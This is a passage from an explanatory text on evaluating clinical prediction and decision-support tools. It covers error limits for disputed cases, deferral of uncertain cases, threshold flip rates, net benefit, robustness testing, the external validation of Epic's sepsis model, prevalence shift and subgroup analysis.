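Under either rule, nearly half of the confirmations were wrong, because insufficient videos far outnumbered sufficient ones. Xiang and colleagues found no threshold that could guarantee that at most 30% of confirmations would be wrong. They don't claim the tool is clinically useful yet, and they call a 10% limit lax for a check before clipping.

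The test results are consistent with the certified rule's limit on disputed videos but don't prove that the tool meets it. The tool made two errors on 39 disputed videos, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to 15.3%. With so few videos, the test could have shown with 95% confidence that the rate was below 10% only if the tool had made no errors.

The mathematical guarantee also doesn't fully cover the tool as tested, because it assumes that the cases are independent and come from the same population. Videos from one hospital can resemble each other, and disputed videos made up 27% of the insufficient videos in development but only 16% in the test. In a separate check on the development data, Xiang and colleagues left out one vendor or country at a time when setting the threshold, then counted false confirmations of disputed videos from the missing group. Over all these trials,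 the certified rule made 12 in 238, against 49 for the standard rule.

A less strict method gave a better compromise in this test. It chose a threshold to keep the average error rate of every group within the limit, without the extra margin for chance. Like the certified rule, it confirmed two of the 39 disputed videos, but it confirmed 11 of the 62 sufficient ones on time, compared with six for the certified rule. However, when Xiang and colleagues repeatedly resampled the development data, the less strict method broke at least one limit in 32% of trials, compared with 1.6% for the certified rule. They tried the less strict method on the test videos only after seeing the main results, so its advantage there needs confirmation.

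### Why a more accurate tool can make this worse

Disputed videos look more like sufficient ones than clearly insufficient videos do, so they tend to get higher scores. If the overall rate of false confirmations stays at 10%, a tool that gets better at rejecting clearly insufficient videos must make more errors on disputed ones. With the proportions in the development data, halving the error rate on clearly insufficient videos from 6% to 3% raises the rate on disputed videos from 21% to 29%.

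Xiang and colleagues prove that this happens whenever a tool estimates what experts would say with less noise and the overall error rate stays fixed. The evidence that it happens with real models is weaker. Among 11 versions of their tool, the more accurate ones generally confirmed more disputed videos, but the uncertainty interval for the correlation ran from −0.03 to 0.92. On the test videos, a less accurate version confirmed 12 disputed videos, while the main version confirmed eight.

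Xiang and colleagues count confirming a disputed video as an error, even though one expert in three agreed with the tool, because the check is meant to catch cases in which a surgeon is satisfied but most experts would not be. All eight disputed videos that the standard rule confirmed lacked a majority for one of two criteria, and in five of them that criterion was the one most directly tied to mistaken anatomy. This is a good reason to limit these errors separately, but it doesn't show that they lead to more injuries, because none of the data sets on this surgical view records bile duct injuries.

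### Small groups and limits that no threshold can meet

The statistical test also sets a minimum size for each group. Even if the tool makes no errors, an evaluator needs at least 22 cases to support a limit of 10% with 90% confidence, 45 for 5%, and 230 for 1%. The 135 disputed videos were therefore too few to support a 1% limit.

The same calculation applies to the invented Tool B. It missed 20 of the 50 events in patients with weakened immune systems, but the hospital group could accept at most one miss if it wanted 90% confidence that the true miss rate was below 10%.

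Sometimes no threshold can meet the limit for a group. In *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?*, Lazem and Teahan (2026) tested when a compressed language model can replace the full version in checking information extracted from patient records. The model accepts or rejects each item, and the limit is 5% disagreement between the two versions on the decisions left to the compressed one. One compressed model met this limit overall but disagreed with the full version on 17.4% of its rejections.

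Lazem and Teahan then set separate limits for acceptances and rejections. For three of the 11 models, no threshold for rejections met the limit, because there were either too few cases or too many disagreements. Their procedure sends all rejections by those models to the full version. This protects against errors that compression introduces, but not errors that the full version also makes.

### Deferring uncertain cases

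A decision-support tool can similarly leave uncertain cases to people. Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, tested a rule for doing this when allocating kidneys from deceased donors. In the United States, transplant organisations normally offer each kidney to patients in a fixed order of priority. Kidneys deteriorate while they are being offered, and nearly 30% of those recovered in 2023 were never transplanted. Offering a kidney out of order can prevent it from going unused, but patients with higher priority are passed over.

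The tool estimates the probability that one of the first 100 patients in the sequence will accept the kidney. Pollack and colleagues gave a weight of 1 to the error of keeping a hard-to-place kidney in the sequence and 0.5 to the error of removing an easily placed one. With these weights, the kidney should stay in the sequence if the probability is at least 1 / (1 + 0.5), or two-thirds.

Two models sort kidneys with explicit rules, such as limits on the donor's creatinine level, a measure of kidney function. Each rule has a 99% confidence interval for the share of kidneys meeting it that are placed with a patient early. A model recommends an action only if the whole interval lies on one side of two-thirds. For example, it recommends keeping a kidney in the sequence if the interval is 92% to 94%, recommends taking it out if the interval is 3% to 7%, and abstains if the interval is 49% to 71%.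 The tool acts if both models recommend the same action or if only one makes a recommendation. It defers the kidney if both abstain or if they disagree.

On 21,574 test kidneys, the tool decided 93.5% of cases and deferred 6.5%. A more complex model, XGBoost, reviewed the deferred kidneys in place of people, so the results don't show how well human reviewers would have done.

| Recommendation | Share of kidneys | Accuracy of the rules | Average cost of the rules | Average cost of XGBoost |
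|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models agree | 79.4% | 84.9% | 0.114 | 0.108 |
| Only the decision tree recommends | 7.8% | 56.5% | 0.287 | 0.224 |
| Only the other set of rules recommends | 6.4% | 60.6% | 0.267 | 0.222 |
| Deferred | 6.5% | None | None | 0.202 |

The tool did well when the two models agreed but much worse when only one made a recommendation. XGBoost also had a lower average cost on the deferred kidneys than on those with only one recommendation, so the tool didn't pick out the hardest cases for review.

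The confidence interval for a rule describes the average for all kidneys that match it, not the outcome for one kidney. One rule had an interval of 50% to 66%, so the tool takes these kidneys out of the sequence. If the true share is 58%, removal will be wrong for most of them, but the average loss is still lower (0.29) than if they stayed in (0.42). More data would narrow the interval but would not make the outcome for any single kidney easier to predict.

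If the tool acted only when both models agreed, it would defer 20.6% of kidneys, and the average cost across all kidneys would fall from 0.143 to 0.135. Using XGBoost for every kidney would lower it further, to 0.131. The tool's main benefit is therefore that experts can read and challenge its rules.

The interval rule also does not limit either kind of error. With XGBoost's decisions included, the tool kept 25% of hard-to-place kidneys in the sequence. A transplant organisation that considered this rate too dangerous would need to set a separate limit on it, as Xiang and colleagues did for false confirmations.

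Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, describe a system that diagnoses patients, automatically accepts the half of cases with the strongest evidence, and leaves the rest to doctors. A hospital first tests the system on its own cases, and can switch on automatic acceptance only if the lower confidence bound on the accuracy of the accepted diagnoses is at least 95%. If the system accepts 150 of 300 test cases, at most three of those 150 diagnoses can be wrong.

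If the system fails, it can diagnose each patient five times and accept the cases in which the answers agree most. If that also fails, it defers every case. On common acute conditions, about 99% of the accepted diagnoses were correct, and a single run was usually enough. On a set of consultations from many specialties, only 55% of the diagnoses were correct, and the system deferred every case even after Qiu and colleagues relaxed the limit to 90%.

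Repeating the diagnosis helped when the model misread the evidence in only some runs. It didn't help with some liver cancer cases that lacked scans or radiologists' conclusions, because the model made the same mistake across runs. Like 12 images of a sign taken in the same fog, five matching answers aren't independent evidence, because they can all be wrong for the same reason.

A tool that defers every case makes no errors of its own, so it can meet any limit on them. The acceptance criteria therefore also need a maximum share of deferred cases, based on how many the staff can review properly. The evaluator should test the reviewers' decisions on deferred cases and count any events they miss towards the same limit as the tool's misses.

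## Testing whether decisions hold when the threshold moves

An evaluator's results for missed cases, false alarms and cost apply only at the threshold used in the test. Hospitals often change the threshold once a tool is in use, and sometimes the scores shift while the threshold stays the same. The evaluator therefore needs to know how much the tool's decisions change and whether the changes do harm.

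### Why thresholds move

Changes in staffing are one reason an alert threshold may move. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) models a sepsis alert that a physician assistant has to answer. The assistant can monitor only a fixed number of patients per shift, and new alerts compete for the assistant's time with patients already in treatment, first come, first served. A ward that loses staff may have to raise the threshold to keep up with the alerts. The review *Progress in sepsis prediction models* recommends setting the threshold according to the available beds and staff, and checking how the best threshold changes as they change.

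Local policy can also move the threshold. Doctors may offer the drug tamoxifen to women whose risk of breast cancer exceeds a set value. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* reports a historical threshold of 1.66%, a current US recommendation of 3%, and frequent use of 2%. A clinic that moves from 1.66% to 3% almost doubles its threshold without changing the model. A policy can also fix a result and let the threshold vary, as Wong and colleagues did when they set each health system's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

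Some organisations plan to retune the threshold. *ClinGuard* (2026), a governance framework for clinical AI, starts a tool in "shadow mode", in which it records its verdicts but triggers no action. Clinicians then review a sample of cases, many of them close to the threshold, and the person responsible picks a new threshold by balancing alerts against misses. If signs of alert fatigue later pass a set ceiling, the tool goes back to shadow mode.

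Drift in the scores has the same effect as moving the threshold. If every predicted risk falls to 0.7 times its former value, a threshold of 10% flags only the patients who would previously have scored at least 14.3%. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) tracked the first version of Epic's sepsis model at an unchanged threshold of 6. Between the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, the share of patients with an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Daily alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses complained.

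### Counting the decisions that change

The RISED framework of Bellibatlu and colleagues has two measures of how sensitive decisions are to the threshold. The threshold flip rate is the share of cases whose decision changes between a reference threshold t₀ and another threshold t. The boundary width is the share of cases whose scores are within a set distance of t₀, five percentage points by default.

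If F(t) is the share of cases that score below t, then

flip rate = |F(t) − F(t₀)|

By default, RISED tries 17 thresholds from 0.10 to 0.90. A tool should have a flip rate of at most 10% at each threshold and a boundary width of at most 15%. Bellibatlu and colleagues describe these limits as starting values that users should adjust. They chose 10% because they consider a larger change in which patients are flagged to be substantial.

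They illustrate the test with a model trained on artificial patient records, 30% of which had the event. On 2,000 test patients, with a reference threshold of 0.50, the worst flip rate was 19.9%, at a threshold of 0.10. The model therefore failed, as did models for five of the six real health data sets they tried. However, moving the threshold five points from the reference in either direction flipped only about 2% of decisions, and the boundary width was 3.6%.

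The flip rate never falls as the threshold moves further from the reference, so the worst result always comes from one end of the sweep. The 15 thresholds in between don't affect whether a tool passes. With a reference of 0.50, a tool passes only if at most 10% of its scores lie between 0.10 and 0.50 and at most 10% lie between 0.50 and 0.90. At least 80% of its scores must then be below 0.10 or above 0.90, which is a very demanding requirement for a tool that predicts uncertain events.

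The boundary width adds little to the flip rates. It is roughly the sum of the flip rates five points above and five points below the reference, so a width above 20% means at least one of those rates is above 10%. The width limit matters on its own only for tools with a width between 15% and 20%.

### Why a low flip rate can be a bad sign

The flip rate depends on the tool's scores but not on patients' outcomes. If an evaluator randomly shuffled the outcomes among the patients, the scores would predict them no better than chance, but the flip rate would stay the same.

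Suppose 500 of 10,000 patients have an event, and a tool gives everyone a score of 0.05. The tool can't distinguish one patient from another, but it flags no one at any threshold between 0.10 and 0.90, so its flip rate over that range is zero. Its boundary width at 0.50 is also zero.

A second tool gives 1,500 of the same patients a 25% risk, and 375 of them have the event. It gives the other 8,500 a risk of about 1.5%, and 125 of them have it. Its probabilities are correct, and at a threshold of 0.10 it catches three-quarters of events by flagging 15% of patients. But this useful tool fails the test because those 1,500 patients are flagged at 0.10 and not at 0.50, which makes the flip rate 15%.

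The reference threshold causes this failure. When an event is rare, few patients have a risk above 50%, so almost every patient flagged at 10% counts as a flip, and the flip rate is then the share of patients that the tool flags at 10%. If the hospital took 10% as its reference and considered thresholds from 5% to 20%, the same tool would have no flips. Real scores are more spread out, so a sensible range can also produce many flips, but those flips would come from threshold changes that the hospital might actually make.

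When a tool fails the test, Bellibatlu and colleagues advise its developers to plot the scores first. They suggest adding inputs that separate patients better if the scores cluster near the threshold. This advice makes sense if staff would use the reference threshold. In the example, no score is near 0.50, so the evaluator should change the reference threshold before anyone changes the model.

A supplier could also pass the test by making the tool worse. If it replaced every score below 0.50 with 0.01 and every other score with 0.99, the flags at 0.50 would stay the same and the flip rate would fall to zero, but the hospital could no longer catch more events by lowering the threshold. Being able to trade false alarms for misses is one of the main reasons to have a score, and it requires some decisions to flip when the threshold moves.

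Tools that rank patients about equally well can have different flip rates. On the artificial records, Bellibatlu and colleagues also tested a logistic regression and a random forest. All three models had an AUROC between 0.955 and 0.963, but their worst flip rates ranged from 18.6% to 30.6%. The flip rate alone doesn't show whether the extra flips came from more cautious probabilities or from worse ones.

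### Choosing the range from costs

RISED's default range isn't tied to any particular decision. Hardly any decision could justify both 0.10 and 0.90 as thresholds, because they imply opposite views of which error is worse. The three tamoxifen thresholds all lie below the range, so the default test would not cover them.

The evaluator should instead base the range of thresholds on the decision. *A Consequentialist Critique* suggests setting the lower limit where the harms of acting would outweigh any realistic benefit, and the upper limit where no patient would insist on that much certainty before acting. Van Calster and colleagues used a range of this kind, 5% to 40%, for ADNEX.

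Whether a model passes can depend on the range of thresholds tested. In RISED's artificial example, the flip rate exceeded 10% only at thresholds of 0.25 or lower and 0.80 or higher. The software also reports results for a narrower band, 0.30 to 0.70, where the model stayed within the 10% limit.

It can also change which model looks best. *A Consequentialist Critique* compares four models of breast cancer risk by averaging their Brier loss (the weighted cost of errors from the Brier curve) over only the plausible thresholds, from a to b:

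average Brier loss = [average of (y − s′)² − average of (y − y′)²] / (b − a)

Here s′ and y′ are the score and the outcome (0 or 1) after raising any value below a to a and lowering any value above b to b. With a = 0 and b = 1, this is the ordinary Brier score. One of the four models was trained with a focus on the 2% threshold. Its ordinary Brier score was the worst, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others, but between 1.66% and 3% its loss was about 18% lower than theirs. Small changes to the limits didn't alter this ranking. None of the models had an AUROC much above 0.6, so the example is better evidence that the range matters than that the winning model is good.

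An average across thresholds can hide a bad result at one of them, so the evaluator should also show misses, false alarms and net benefit across the whole range, next to the results of acting on everyone and on no one.

### Keeping the costs fixed when only the threshold moves

Net benefit weights false alarms more heavily at higher thresholds, so it can fall when only the threshold has changed. On the ADNEX data, giving every woman advanced surgery has a net benefit of 0.458 at a threshold of 5% and 0.142 at 40%. Values at different thresholds are comparable only under the cost assumptions that Millard and colleagues describe, so a falling curve isn't evidence that a tool has become less useful.

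The right comparison depends on why the threshold moved. If doctors disagree about how bad a miss is, the evaluator should give each threshold its own weight and compare the tool with acting on every patient or none at that threshold. If the threshold moved because of staffing or drift, a missed cancer is as harmful as before, so the weight should stay at the agreed ratio of harms while the threshold changes.

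With the weight fixed, the link to the flip rate is simple. Suppose lowering the threshold adds a share f of all cases to those flagged, and a share q of the added cases are events. If c is the threshold that the costs imply, then

change in net benefit = f × (q − c) / (1 − c)

Here f is the flip rate. The other factor depends on q, the event rate among the flipped cases, which the flip rate does not measure. Flips don't change net benefit if q equals c, but even a few can change it a lot if q is far from c.

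Two invented tools show both possibilities. Each is tested on 10,000 patients, of whom 1,000 have the event. A miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, so c is 10%. The hospital plans to use a 10% threshold but expects that it could move to 8% or 12%.

| Tool C | Flagged | Missed events | False alarms | Flips from 10% | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 8% | 4,000 | 200 | 3,200 | 15% | 0.044 |
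| Threshold 10% | 2,500 | 335 | 1,835 | – | 0.046 |
| Threshold 12% | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 15% | 0.044 |

Tool C gives 3,000 patients a risk between 8% and 12%, and about 10% of them have the event. Moving the threshold by two points changes 15% of decisions but reduces net benefit by less than 0.002. For these patients, the harms of flagging and not flagging are almost equal, so on average it matters little whether the tool flags them.

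| Tool D | Flagged | Missed events | False alarms | Flips from 10% | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 8% | 1,300 | 280 | 580 | 1% | 0.066 |
| Threshold 10% | 1,200 | 340 | 540 | – | 0.060 |
| Threshold 12% | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 2% | 0.044 |

Raising the threshold to 12% changes only 2% of Tool D's decisions, but it removes about a quarter of the tool's net benefit. Tool D badly underestimates the risk of 200 patients who score between 10% and 12%, of whom 160 have the event. These might be patients whose most important blood test isn't back yet. The higher threshold misses all 160 and avoids only 40 false alarms.

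A well-calibrated tool can't behave like Tool D. The patients whose decisions flip when its threshold moves between 10% and 12% have an event rate in that range, so even a flip rate of 30% would reduce net benefit by less than 0.007. Serious harm from a small move in the threshold is therefore a sign of poor calibration near it. Larger moves can do harm even when calibration is perfect, because the flipped patients' risks can be far from c.

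*ClinGuard* calls for clinicians to review a sample of cases near the threshold, and an evaluator could use that sample to estimate q. The evaluator would have to correct for any deliberate oversampling, and the reviewers would have to judge whether each patient had the event, as well as whether the alert seemed reasonable.

### When to use each measure

Net benefit is the better measure of whether moving the threshold would leave patients worse off. Unlike the flip rate, it also depends on the direction of the move. *From Clinical Risk Prediction to Operational Decisions* (2026) tested a system that uses predicted risks to set staffing in intensive care. Multiplying the risks by 1.3 raised average cost by 24% and reduced the average staffing shortage by 13%. Multiplying them by 0.7 increased the shortage by 83%. An evaluator who only counted changed decisions could easily have treated the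 two changes in risk as equally serious.

The flip rate is the better measure when workload has to be predictable. Lowering a threshold only adds flags and raising it only removes them, so the flip rate is exactly the change in the share of cases that staff have to review. For Tool C, net benefit is almost the same at all three thresholds, but the number of flagged patients ranges from 1,000 to 4,000. If staff can check only 2,500 patients and take them in order of arrival, at the 8% threshold they reach about 500 of the 800 flagged events and 2,000 false alarms. Net benefit falls to 0.028, about 40% lower than at 10%. The ordinary calculation does not include this loss because it counts every flag as acted on.

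A limit on workload, though, should be set in alerts per shift rather than as a share of all patients. If lowering the threshold raises the share of flagged patients from 2% to 6%, the flip rate is only 4%, well within RISED's limit, but staff get three times as many alerts.

*Forecasting cumulative intraoperative hypotension burden* (2026), a study of warnings about low blood pressure during surgery, limits workload directly by capping alerts that match no event. One of its rules produced 0.23 such alerts per hour, or about one every four hours, and caught 16% of the cases it could have caught. The study states that this cap isn't a net-benefit analysis because it doesn't specify how harmful missed and unnecessary warnings are. Staff could cope with that number of alerts, but the cap can't show whether missing 84% of those cases is acceptable.

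A hospital can calculate the flip rate using only this morning's patient scores. Net benefit cannot be calculated until outcomes are known, and treatment may have changed those outcomes. A sudden rise in the share of patients near the threshold is a good reason to investigate, even before anyone knows whether it is harmful.

If the number of places is fixed, neither measure is quite right. A clinic that can see 50 patients a week takes the 50 with the highest scores, so the threshold is the fiftieth-highest score. If the clinic gains ten places, ten decisions change, however good the tool is. When the number of places is fixed, *A Consequentialist Critique* recommends precision or recall among the selected patients, and shows that both rank tools in the same order as net benefit does.

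Many hospitals will care about both harm and workload, and can set a limit for each before the test. The hospital in the example could require that, at every threshold from 8% to 12%, net benefit be no more than 0.005 below its value at 10% and the tool flag no more than 3,000 of 10,000 patients. Tool C would flag too many patients at 8%, and Tool D would lose too much net benefit at 12%, though each would meet the other limit. The hospital would still need a separate limit on missed events, because Tool C's misses rise from 200 to 500 over a range where its net benefit barely changes.

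## Testing whether results hold under other operating conditions

Moving the threshold changes which scores lead to a flag, but not the patients or their scores. Other changes alter the scores, the mix of patients or the definition of an event, and a new threshold may not restore the earlier results.

### Robustness of what, and to what

An evaluator has to specify which aspect of performance must stay stable and which changes it must withstand. Tamponi and colleagues call these "robustness of what" and "robustness to what".

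Which aspect of performance matters most depends on which errors are worse. Tamponi and colleagues give the example of a filter that selects harmless videos for children, which needs high precision because showing a harmful video is worse than leaving out a harmless one. A shop looking for shoplifters may care more about recall if its staff can cope with false alerts. The evaluator measures the chosen aspect under normal conditions, then decides how far it may fall under others. Tamponi and colleagues expect that margin to be smaller where the risks are higher.

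The changes worth testing depend on the use, the data and the type of model. Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies that used convolutional neural networks, a common type of image-recognition model, to find disease in medical images. One study tested a model that looked for kidney cancer in tissue slides against six kinds of attack, in which someone deliberately alters an image to cause an error. The other trained a model to look for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, then tested it on X-rays from the United States. Resistance to attacks is little help if the main danger is a new population, and vice versa.

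Both studies compared the AUROC before and after the change. An evaluator should also repeat the calibration plot and the error counts at the threshold in use, because the AUROC can't show whether those have changed.

### Re-encoded and noisy inputs

Two hospitals can record the same patient differently. They may code diagnoses with different editions of the International Classification of Diseases, such as the ninth and tenth, or report blood glucose in different units, such as mg/dL and mmol/L. A normal reading of 100 mg/dL is about 5.6 mmol/L, so a tool that expects mg/dL and doesn't convert the units would treat 5.6 as dangerously low.

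To test for this, the evaluator re-encodes every record in the test set without changing the patient's condition, runs the tool again and compares the decisions. Bellibatlu and colleagues call each such change a perturbation and define its flip rate as

perturbation flip rate = cases whose decision changes / all cases

In RISED, the average flip rate over all perturbations should be below 5%. The order of the patients should also stay nearly the same, with a rank correlation above 0.95 between the old and new scores for every perturbation.

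Bellibatlu and colleagues perturbed their artificial patient records in four ways: adding random noise at two levels, and multiplying every patient's age by 1.05 or 1.06. The flip rates ranged from 2.5% to 10.1% and averaged 6.4%, so the model failed. Both noise tests exceeded 5%, but both age tests stayed below it, so the model would have passed if they had tried only the age changes.

The average flip rate depends as much on the chosen perturbations as on the model, as Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge. They treat random noise as a baseline and advise evaluators to use changes the hospital will face, such as its own move to new diagnosis codes. An average can also hide one serious failure. If nine perturbations change nothing and a tenth flips 40% of decisions, the average is 4% and the tool passes. Evaluators can avoid this by setting a separate limit for each realistic perturbation.

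Like the threshold flip rate, this measure does not account for outcomes. Noise can also add and remove flags at the same time, so the number of flagged patients may stay constant while the tool flags different people.

Even a small number of flipped decisions can do harm. In the invented noise test on Tool B, only 40 of 10,000 decisions changed, a flip rate of 0.4%. If 30 of those 40 were patients with an event who lost their flag, Tool B's misses would rise from 25 to 55, or from 5% to 11% of events, which exceeds the hospital group's 10% limit. The evaluator should therefore recalculate misses, false alarms and cost on the altered records, and check calibration if staff see the probabilities.

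A very low flip rate doesn't mean a tool predicts well. A model that predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital had an average flip rate of 0.04%, but an AUROC of only 0.636.

### New hospitals and new definitions

External validation means testing a tool on data from a place or period that its developers didn't use. A new hospital differs in many ways at once, including its patients, equipment and record-keeping, so the cause of a fall in performance there can be hard to identify.

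Bellibatlu and colleagues treat the first version of Epic's sepsis model as the standard example. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of it on 38,455 hospitalisations. The model had an AUROC of 0.63, missed 67% of sepsis cases and raised alerts for 18% of hospitalisations. Random alerts at the same rate would have caught about 18% of cases, so the model's 33% was less than twice as good as chance. Epic released a revised version in 2022, but more than 100 organisations still used the original in August 2025.

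Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the difference to what each side counted as a success. Epic developed the model on cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and dated the onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and discarded scores produced after a clinician had stepped in. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but answered a different question.

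The drop to 0.63 therefore reflects both a change of hospital and a change of definition. It is strong evidence that Epic's figure didn't give hospitals the information they needed, and weaker evidence that the model performs worse in new hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation* reports AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 across external validations of this version, so results elsewhere also varied widely.

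Two studies from 2026 help separate the two effects. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, changed only the definition of sepsis. They trained the second version of Epic's model on one health system's past patients, ran it silently on 198,494 encounters at nine hospitals in that system, and compared the same scores with three official definitions.

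| Definition of sepsis | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research, and training this model | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.11 |

The AUROC varied by 0.09 across sepsis definitions, although the patients and scores were identical. It was highest for a definition that the model wasn't trained on. The AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when Dutta and colleagues kept only the scores from before a doctor first ordered a lactic acid test, which is often an early sign that someone suspects sepsis.

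Wong and colleagues used the same definition across four health systems. The second version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across those systems, about the same spread as Dutta and colleagues found between definitions. The first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. The second version was both more accurate and more consistent, but two versions of one product are too few to show whether accuracy and robustness generally go together.

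The model did worst at the two centres that treat the most complex patients. Wong and colleagues suggest that sepsis is harder to predict when it starts in hospital than when patients arrive with it. They also point to missing blood tests, because the model can't give reliable scores in the first hour without a complete blood count. They therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a result was available, which removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory.

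These exclusions affect the comparison between sites. Wong and colleagues set each threshold to catch 60% of the remaining cases. The excluded patients got no usable warning, and if they are counted as misses, the share caught falls to 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory. An evaluator should report such exclusions for each site, since a hospital with slower laboratories could otherwise look as well protected as one with faster ones.

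Developers sometimes refit a model when it performs worse at a new site. *External Validation of a Machine Learning Model to Predict Postpartum Hemorrhage* (2025) tested a model that predicts severe bleeding after birth and had performed well on its original US data. The model's AUROC was only 0.60 on 87,662 deliveries at eight hospitals in the north-eastern United States. The researchers then trained a new model on the local data with the same inputs, and its AUROC was 0.75.

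That recovery shows that the inputs still contained useful information about who would bleed, but not that the original model was robust, because the hospitals would be using the refitted model instead. The refitted model also overestimated the risk across a range of predictions, so it needed recalibration and another test before anyone relied on its probabilities.

To test whether results hold at a new site, the evaluator keeps the model, the threshold and the definition of an event fixed and repeats the main measurements there. In *Answering the Call to Go Beyond Accuracy*, Natali, Campagner and Cabitza recommend measuring discrimination, calibration and utility, using a measure such as net benefit for utility. They plot the results against how similar the new data are to the training data. Steady results are better evidence of robustness when the new patients are very different from those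 in the training data than when they are nearly the same.

Their measure of similarity is the p-value from a test of whether both data sets come from the same distribution, so with 100,000 patients even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. The evaluator should therefore also report how the sites differ, for example by giving the average age and the share of emergency admissions at each.

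If no external data exist yet, Natali and colleagues suggest splitting the original data in many ways and looking at the worst result. They call this "potential robustness". It is weaker evidence than a test on external data, because every split comes from the same source.

### A different prevalence

An evaluator can work out part of the effect of a new site without any new data. Suppose a tool catches 80% of events (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90% of non-events (its specificity). A hospital has used it in a specialist clinic, where 10% of patients have the disease, and now wants to use it for general screening, where 2% do. If π is the prevalence, then

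precision = sensitivity × π / [sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)]

expected cost = C_FN × (1 − sensitivity) × π + C_FP × (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

With a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm, the results for 10,000 patients are:

| | Clinic, 10% prevalence | Screening, 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Events caught | 800 | 160 |
| Events missed | 200 | 40 |
| False alarms | 900 | 980 |
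| Precision | 47% | 14% |
| Accuracy | 89.0% | 89.8% |
| Expected cost per patient | 0.270 | 0.134 |
| Cost per patient if nobody is flagged | 0.900 | 0.180 |
| Net benefit | 0.070 | 0.005 |

Nearly half of the tool's flags are correct in the clinic, compared with one in seven in screening. Yet accuracy is slightly higher in screening, and the expected cost is half as large because there are fewer events to miss. Compared with flagging nobody, however, the tool reduces the expected cost by only 0.046 per patient in screening, against 0.63 in the clinic. If the prevalence fell below about 1.4%, the hospital would do better to flag nobody. The evaluator should therefore compare a tool's expected cost with that of the alternatives at the same prevalence, rather than with the tool's own cost in another setting.

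The tool's probabilities also become wrong. If events and non-events look the same in both places and only their proportions differ, then

new odds = old odds × (new prevalence odds / old prevalence odds)

The last factor is (0.02/0.98) / (0.10/0.90), or about 0.18. If the tool was well calibrated in the clinic, a screening patient who scores 10% has a true risk of about 2%. To flag people whose risk is at least 10%, the hospital would have to raise the threshold to about 38% or correct the probabilities. Either change would alter the sensitivity and specificity, so the evaluator would have to recalculate the whole table.

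The evaluator can run the same test on the original patient records. To simulate the move from 10% to 2%, the evaluator counts each event as 0.2 of a case and each non-event as 1.09, then recalculates precision, cost, net benefit and calibration. The AUROC doesn't need recalculating, because this weighting can't change it.

However, real populations usually differ in more than prevalence. Dutta and colleagues report results for each triage level, the urgency that emergency staff assign to patients on arrival.

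| Triage level | Encounters | With sepsis (Sepsis-3) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less urgent | 25,534 | 0.1% | 0.95 |
| Urgent | 96,182 | 1.8% | 0.88 |
| Emergent | 53,647 | 5.0% | 0.86 |
| Immediate | 1,245 | 18.2% | 0.74 |

The AUROC falls as sepsis becomes more common across these groups, though it would stay about the same if only the prevalence differed. It probably falls because, in the most urgent group, even the patients without sepsis are very ill and look more like those who have it. The hand calculation is therefore a good first estimate of how many alerts will be false, but it can't replace a test on patients from the new setting.

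### Subgroups

The overall AUROC in Dutta and colleagues' study was 0.89, but it was 0.75 among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, who made up about three-quarters of all sepsis cases. The overall figure is higher because 68% of encounters ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and it is fairly easy to give a septic patient a higher score than someone with a minor injury.

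The relevant figure depends on who receives the alerts. Emergency staff have to find septic patients among everyone who arrives, without knowing who will later be admitted. Ward staff see only the patients who were ill enough to stay, so the overall AUROC would overstate how well the tool performs on their patients.

In a subgroup test, the evaluator lists the groups before seeing any results. For each group, the evaluator then calculates the AUROC, plots calibration and calculates the error rates at the threshold in use. By default, RISED allows a gap of at most 0.05 between the highest and lowest AUROC, and an expected calibration error of at most 0.10 in any group. The diabetes model that was stable under noise had an AUROC gap of 0.262.

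A gap in performance between groups doesn't by itself show that a tool is unfair to one of them. Patients over 75 may be harder to rank because they are more alike in the characteristics that predict the event. Wong and colleagues found that differences in performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity mostly followed differences in how common sepsis was in each group.

Similar AUROCs across groups do not show that all groups are equally safe. Suppose a tool gives one group scores half as high as those of other patients with the same risk. The group's AUROC is unaffected, but many more of its patients who have events fall below the shared threshold. The group's miss rate and calibration plot would reveal the problem.

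Small groups can produce absurd results. RISED leaves out groups with fewer than 30 patients, but the number of events matters more than the number of patients. In its artificial data, only six of the 1,835 patients aged 18 to 44 had the event, so a test set with a fifth of the data would contain about one such patient.

Dutta and colleagues reported results for 1,397 obstetric encounters. Only one was a case of sepsis under the surveillance definition, and the AUROC was 0.04, far worse than chance. Under Sepsis-3 there was also one case, and the AUROC was 0.80. With a single event, the AUROC is the share of other patients who scored lower than that person.

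The confidence intervals were very narrow, at 0.03 to 0.05 and 0.78 to 0.81, but Dutta and colleagues calculated them by resampling their own data, which cannot add a second septic patient. An evaluator should therefore set a minimum number of events for each group and report groups with fewer events as untested, rather than as passed or failed.

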